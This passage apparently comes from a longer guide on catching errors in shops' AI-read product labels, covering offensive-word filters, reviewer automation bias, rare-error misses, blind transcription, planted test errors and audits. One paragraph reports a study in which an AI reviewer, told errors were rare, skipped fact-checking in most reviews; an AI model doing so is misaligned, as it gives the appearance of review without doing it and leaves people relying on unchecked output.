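The OCR filter missed half of the pictures from SDXL, but a word filter wouldn't necessarily miss half of a shop's offensive titles. The researchers used only words that Detoxify recognized when spelled correctly, so the filter failed because the generator misspelled the word or the OCR engine misread it. The filter did best on pictures from FLUX, the generator that spells best. Some of SDXL's text may have been too garbled to offend anyone, although Kumar and colleagues show examples from SD3 that a person would recognize at once but Detoxify scored below 0.1.

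A shop's filter checks the title it is about to publish. If the model writes "SHIT", even a simple list will stop it. The danger lies in slightly different spellings, such as "SH1T", and in words that the model runs together, such as "SHITCITRUS". Looser matching catches more of these but also stops innocent products. Here is how four rules would treat five words if the list contained SHIT and ASS:

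| Matching rule | SHIT | SH1T | SHITCITRUS | SHIRT | GLASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words only | Stopped | Missed | Missed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Listed word anywhere in the text | Stopped | Missed | Stopped | Allowed | Stopped by mistake |
| Whole words, after changing 1 to I, 0 to O and so on | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Whole words within one character of a listed word | Stopped | Stopped | Missed | Stopped by mistake | Allowed |

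The third rule seems the best starting point, and a shop could add common compounds to the list. The second rule would suit a homeware shop poorly. If 3% of its titles contained words such as "glass" or "brass", a million titles would produce 30,000 false alarms, at a cost of 15,000 dollars. The million images in the earlier example produced only 25 readings of the offensive word, so a reviewer would see about 1,200 harmless titles for each one that mattered. The fourth rule would catch the mug misread as "SHIFT HAPPENS", but it would also stop every shirt and every correctly read bottle of SHIFT, which would make the cost hard to justify.

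Kumar and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers can also restrict harmless text, but their test counted only missed words. It does not show how many harmless brand names a filter would block. A shop can easily measure this by running the filter over its existing catalogue and checking what it blocks.

Some phrases are offensive only in certain contexts, which causes further mistakes. None of the classifiers that Kumar and colleagues tried flagged "Cocks", which can be vulgar or refer to birds. "Yellow fever" means the disease on a hospital poster but can be a sexual remark about Asian people beside certain pictures. A word list can be used to flag such phrases for a reviewer, who needs to see both the photo and the title to judge them.

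### A slur in a Google notification

In February 2026, Google sent a news alert that contained a racial slur. The alert linked to an article about a controversy at the BAFTA film awards, and the slur appeared in a line inviting readers to see more on the subject. According to Futurism, Google explained that its systems had recognized a euphemism for the word on several web pages and then put the word itself in the notification. Google said the error "did not involve AI" and that its safety filters had failed to trigger properly.

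A reading-confidence score wouldn't have helped, because the failure didn't come from misreading an image. The case is more relevant to word filters. The slur is extremely well known, so a gap in a word list probably didn't cause the failure. A filter may have checked the source text, which contained only the euphemism, and not the finished notification. Google's explanation doesn't settle this, but a shop can avoid that mistake by checking the final title just before it goes live, since spelling correction or a title-writing model could introduce an offensive word after an earlier check. The shop should also test regularly, without publishing anything, that the filter blocks listings containing a word on its list.

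Wayfair, eBay, DoorDash and Instacart don't mention publishing an offensive word that their software had misread from a brand name. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies choose which results to publish and are unlikely to put the most embarrassing ones on an engineering blog. News coverage overrepresents offensive errors. A slur in a notification becomes a story once someone posts a screenshot, while an inoffensive misreading, such as MARLOW on a bottle of shampoo, may stay online for years without comment. Neither source shows how common either kind of error is.

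Outsiders can also get the cause of a failure wrong. The trade publication Deadline first reported that AI had generated Google's alert, then published the company's denial. If "SHIT Citrus Cleaner" appeared as a product title in a shop, a customer couldn't tell whether a model had misread the label, a seller had mistyped the name or someone had written it as a joke. The shop could find out if it kept the photo, the model's original reading, the confidence score and every later change to the title.

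## Studies of the people who review the flagged readings

A confidence gate sends doubtful readings to a person, which helps the shop only if that person finds the mistakes. The cost rule assumed that reviewers find them all. In experiments on checking AI output, people missed from a fifth to more than two-thirds of the errors, depending on the kind of error and what the screen showed.

### Published errors with imperfect reviewers

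Published errors are those that pass the gate plus those in the queue that reviewers miss. For $N$ readings,

$$\text{published errors} = N\,\bigl[\,k\,s + (1-k)\,q\,(1-d)\,\bigr]$$

Here $k$ is coverage, $s$ is selective risk, $q$ is the share of queued readings that are wrong, and $d$ is the catch rate, the share of those wrong readings that reviewers find and correct.

Suppose a shop has 100,000 readings and publishes 80% of them without review, at a selective risk of 1%. Of those 80,000 readings, 800 are wrong. The other 20,000 go to reviewers, and 3,000 of those readings (15%) are wrong. If the reviewers catch 80% of these errors, they miss 600, and the shop publishes 1,400 errors in total.

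Better reviewers can remove at most 600 of those errors. A stricter threshold affects both parts of the sum. Suppose it cuts coverage to 60% and selective risk to 0.5%, so that the queue doubles to 40,000 readings and contains 3,500 errors:

| | Pass the gate | Missed in the queue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, 80% caught | 800 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Original threshold, 50% caught | 800 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
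| Stricter threshold, 80% caught | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Stricter threshold, 65% caught | 300 | 1,225 | 1,525 |

If the catch rate falls below about 69%, the stricter threshold leads to more published errors than the original one. The rate could plausibly fall, because reviewers have twice as much to read and errors make up 9% of the queue instead of 15%.

Reviewers can also introduce errors, which the formula leaves out. If they wrongly change 2% of the 17,000 correct readings in the original queue, they add 340 errors.

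### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that it affects both experts and novices and that training or instructions can't prevent it. The review also describes complacency, in which people monitor a machine poorly because other tasks compete for their attention. For a reviewer of flagged readings, answering sellers' messages between readings is a competing task.

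The experiment most like a review queue is by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves and planted several kinds of error. The catch rates differed greatly, and each kind of error has a rough equivalent on a package:

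| Error in the emissions value | Caught | Similar error in a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | MARLOW for MARLOWE |
| A real value from the wrong cell | about 77% | The distributor's name as the brand |
| A value that broke the task's written rules | 31% | The drained weight where the shop's rules ask for net weight |

The 80% catch rate in the example above is therefore reasonable for spelling mistakes but too high for errors that reviewers can catch only if they know the shop's rules.

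Half the participants had to type a correction whenever they rejected a value. They rejected fewer wrong values than the other half, presumably to avoid the extra work. They also rejected fewer correct values, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Many review screens similarly let people accept a reading with one click but make them fill in a text box if they reject it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

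The evidence shown beside a value also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check details extracted from three science articles, 30% of them wrong. Some participants saw the full article, some saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and some saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. Average accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but that average hides a large difference in how many errors they caught. With a share $w$ of answers wrong, the catch rate follows from the published averages:

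$$d = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance rate}}{2w}$$

| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 41% |

People who saw the explanation accepted nearly every correct answer, which kept their accuracy up, but also most of the wrong ones. Reviewers who caught 41% of the errors in the example queue would miss about 1,800 instead of 600.

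The effect may be weaker for brand names, since accuracy didn't differ between the groups on short answers such as the location of a study. The researchers had also told the AI to justify each answer, which made its explanations unusually one-sided. Still, a line such as "the label clearly reads SHIT in white capitals" would add nothing that a reviewer couldn't see in the photo, and it might discourage a closer look.

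It is uncertain whether professional reviewers would do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used crowd workers who had little reason to be careful. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Rating a mammogram takes more judgement than reading a label, so the drop for a shop's reviewers would probably be smaller.

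### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools among other objects on noisy backgrounds. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Later research has confirmed the effect many times. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity makes people much readier to answer "nothing there" without making them worse at telling targets from other objects. Signal detection theory separates these two things. If $H$ is the share of errors a reviewer catches, $F$ is the share of correct readings the reviewer wrongly rejects, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve,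 then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

$d'$ measures a reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct readings, and $c$ measures their reluctance to report an error. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct readings has a $d'$ of 2.56 and a $c$ of 0. If errors become rare and $c$ rises to 0.6 while $d'$ stays the same, the reviewer catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 3% of correct readings.

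Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the true average may be lower than the combined figure. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after each answer whether they were right. A shop that gives its reviewers this feedback may therefore make them too willing to accept readings, since most of it would confirm that the reading was correct.

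In the example queue, 15% of the readings are wrong, which is closer to the milder end of this research. A queue built from a list of offensive words could be much worse. In the earlier million-image example, such a list flagged 25 readings of the offensive word, 20 of them wrong, and might also have flagged 5,000 harmless product names. If all of these went into one queue, only 0.4% of the readings would be offensive misreadings. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The shop can avoid this problem by giving exact matches their own queue, where 20 of the 25 readings would be wrong.

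Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses, which people correct if they can change their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame drifting attention. An undo button would help with haste and shorter shifts might help with drifting attention, and both are inexpensive.

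Most of these experiments involve searching a cluttered picture, whereas a reviewer compares one word with one label. Comparing two photographs of unfamiliar faces may be closer to the reviewer's task. Caruso and colleagues report that rarity caused extra misses in that face task only when people received feedback. The 30% figure is therefore a warning to a shop that its reviewers may miss errors, not an estimate of how many they will miss.

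### Checking an entry and typing it again

Most review screens show the model's reading beside the photo, and the reviewer decides whether they match. Research on data entry suggests this is a weak check. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to three ways of entering 30 sheets of data. One group typed everything once. Another typed it once and then compared the entries with the sheets by eye. The third typed everything twice, and software flagged the mismatches. Checking by eye left about 31 times as many errors as typing twice, and it was not significantly better than typing once.

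The advantage of double entry over checking by eye varies in size. In a later test at Barchard's university, the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, checking by eye left only 2.4 times as many errors as double entry, and double entry took about 45% longer. Students in such tests type around 99% of entries correctly the first time, so the checkers were looking for rare errors, and many were checking their own work. A reviewer should do better than they did with a queue in which 15% of the readings are wrong.

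Typing again works because two independent attempts seldom produce the same mistake. A shop already has one attempt, the model's reading, so it needs only one more. This is called blind transcription:

1. The screen shows the whole photo and a close-up of the label, without the model's reading.
2. The reviewer types the brand exactly as printed, with autocorrect off, or marks it as unreadable.
3. Software compares the two versions and publishes the brand if they match.
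4. If they differ, a second person sees both versions in random order, without knowing which came from the model, and decides.

Reviewers need to see the whole photo because the distributor's name looks like a brand in a close-up. Autocorrect has to be off because it would change FRESSH to FRESH, the same mistake the model makes.

Suppose the shop uses blind transcription for the whole example queue. A review by eye costs 50 cents, and typing costs 45% more. Reviewers repeat the model's mistake on 3% of the 3,000 wrong readings and mistype 1% of the 17,000 correct ones:

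| | By eye | Blind transcription |
|---|---|---|
| First review | $10,000 | $14,500 |
| Second person, 3,080 mismatches | – | $1,540 |
| Errors missed | 600 | 90 |

Blind transcription costs an extra $6,040 and prevents 510 errors, or about $12 per error. That is more than the $5 a misspelling like MARLOW costs the shop, but far less than errors that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Blind transcription makes sense for fields where errors are expensive, such as allergens, and for brand names that resemble an offensive word.

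Comparing the model's reading with what the reviewer types has one serious weakness. If glare completely hides the F on the SHIFT bottle, the reviewer may also type SHIT, and the two versions will match. For words on the offensive list, the shop should require a barcode record or a second photo before it accepts a match.

For ordinary fields, a less demanding option is to show the label for a few seconds before the model's reading appears, so the reviewer can read the name first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that people rely less on an AI's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. Showing the label first is a weaker version of this because it doesn't require an answer, and some reviewers will just wait for the reading.

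### Showing the confidence score

Beck and Irons didn't test whether reviewers do better when they can see a confidence score. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers indirect evidence from an AI model that reviewed drafts and could look up facts to check them. When the researchers told the model that 3% of the drafts were wrong, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. When they gave it the true figure, 30%, it looked something up in all 40. A score of 0.84 beside a reading also suggests that checking is hardly worth the effort, though people may respond less strongly than the model did.

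Whether that is harmful depends on the score's discrimination. Suppose reviewers who see the scores look harder at the lower-scoring half of the queue, so they catch 90% of the errors there but only 60% in the other half:

| Errors in the queue | Missed without scores | Missed with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 in the low half, 800 in the high half | 600 | 540 |
| 1,500 in each half | 600 | 750 |

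Showing reviewers a confidence score helps a little when the score ranks errors well, but a score that ranks them badly does a larger amount of harm, and the calibration studies found many such scores. It is safer to hide the score from reviewers and use it in other ways, such as sending the lowest-scoring readings to two people.

To test whether seeing the confidence scores changes the share of errors its reviewers catch, a shop could hide the scores from a randomly chosen half of them and compare the two groups. It would need about 900 known errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 85%.

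### Planting known errors

The catch rate is the hardest number in the formula to measure, because nobody records the errors that reviewers miss. Airports have the same problem, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require systems that project pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. A shop can similarly add readings it knows are wrong to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 160 of 200, the catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 74% and 85%. Before the listings go live, the software must remove any planted errors that the reviewers missed.

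Planted errors can also improve performance. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among L-shaped figures in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 more displays with feedback, half or all of them containing a T, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays with almost no increase in false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

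The displays added in the Becker experiment doubled or tripled the number of targets. Adding 200 errors to a queue that already has 3,000 is a much smaller increase, so it can be used to measure the catch rate and will not change it much. In a queue where errors are very rare, the same 200 might make reviewers noticeably more alert.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the added displays contained the matching kind. *Counting the Bandages* also warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. Changing a random letter in a brand name would produce easily spotted errors like NORDQL. Actual misreadings from the shop's records, such as BRYCE for BRYNE, make a fairer test. The shop should also track how often reviewers change correct readings, or it may reward people who reject everything.

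### Auditing the published readings

Reviewers never see errors that score above the threshold, so even perfect reviewers would leave 800 of the 1,400 errors in the example uncorrected. They also can't tell from the queue whether that number has changed. If a model update raised selective risk from 1% to 3%, the shop would publish 1,600 more errors while its reviewers saw nothing unusual.

The only direct way to measure the error rate of published readings is to check a random sample of them, as Wayfair does. The sample has to be random because complaints mostly reveal errors that annoy somebody. By the rule of three, setting an upper limit of 0.5% on the error rate requires checking about 600 readings and finding no mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* recommends checking that many for each kind of task before skipping review, so brand names on cosmetics, for example, would need their own 600.

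Auditors are particularly likely to miss errors, because nearly everything they see is correct. Suppose a sample of 3,000 published readings contains 30 errors and the auditors miss 30% of them. They find 21, and the shop estimates that it has published 560 errors when it has published 800. Blind transcription reduces this problem, and a sample is small enough to make it practical. The shop can also mix the audited readings into the ordinary queue without marking them. If it adds the 3,000 to the 20,000 already there, 13% of the combined queue is wrong, and reviewers have no reason to treat the published readings as safe.

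Finding one systematic error in an audit often helps uncover others. If the sample contains a SHIFT bottle whose brand was read as SHIT, the shop should search its catalogue for the same reading and for other products from that brand, which random sampling would probably miss.

### Learning to defer

A confidence gate considers only how likely the model is to be right. Learning to defer refers to methods that also estimate how likely the person is to be right and route each case accordingly. Let $p_m$ be the model's chance of reading a label correctly and $p_h$ the reviewer's. With review cost $r$ and error cost $e$, publishing the model's reading costs $(1-p_m)e$ on average and sending it to the reviewer costs $r + (1-p_h)e$. Review is cheaper when

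$$p_h - p_m > \frac{r}{e}$$

If the reviewer is always right, $p_h$ is 1 and this becomes the earlier cost rule. If a review costs 50 cents and an error costs 5 dollars, the reviewer has to be at least 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the model for review to be worthwhile. A small but sharp label is worth reviewing if the model has an 88% chance of reading it correctly and the reviewer has a 99% chance. A badly blurred label, where the chances are 60% and 65%, isn't worth reviewing and needs a new photo. An ordinary gate with a threshold of 0.90 would send both labels to the review queue.

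To estimate $p_h$, the shop needs reviewers' answers on labels whose correct text it knows. These should include labels that would normally pass the gate, because the queue contains only photos that the model read with low confidence. Reviewers should transcribe the labels without seeing the model's reading, since they may otherwise repeat its mistakes.
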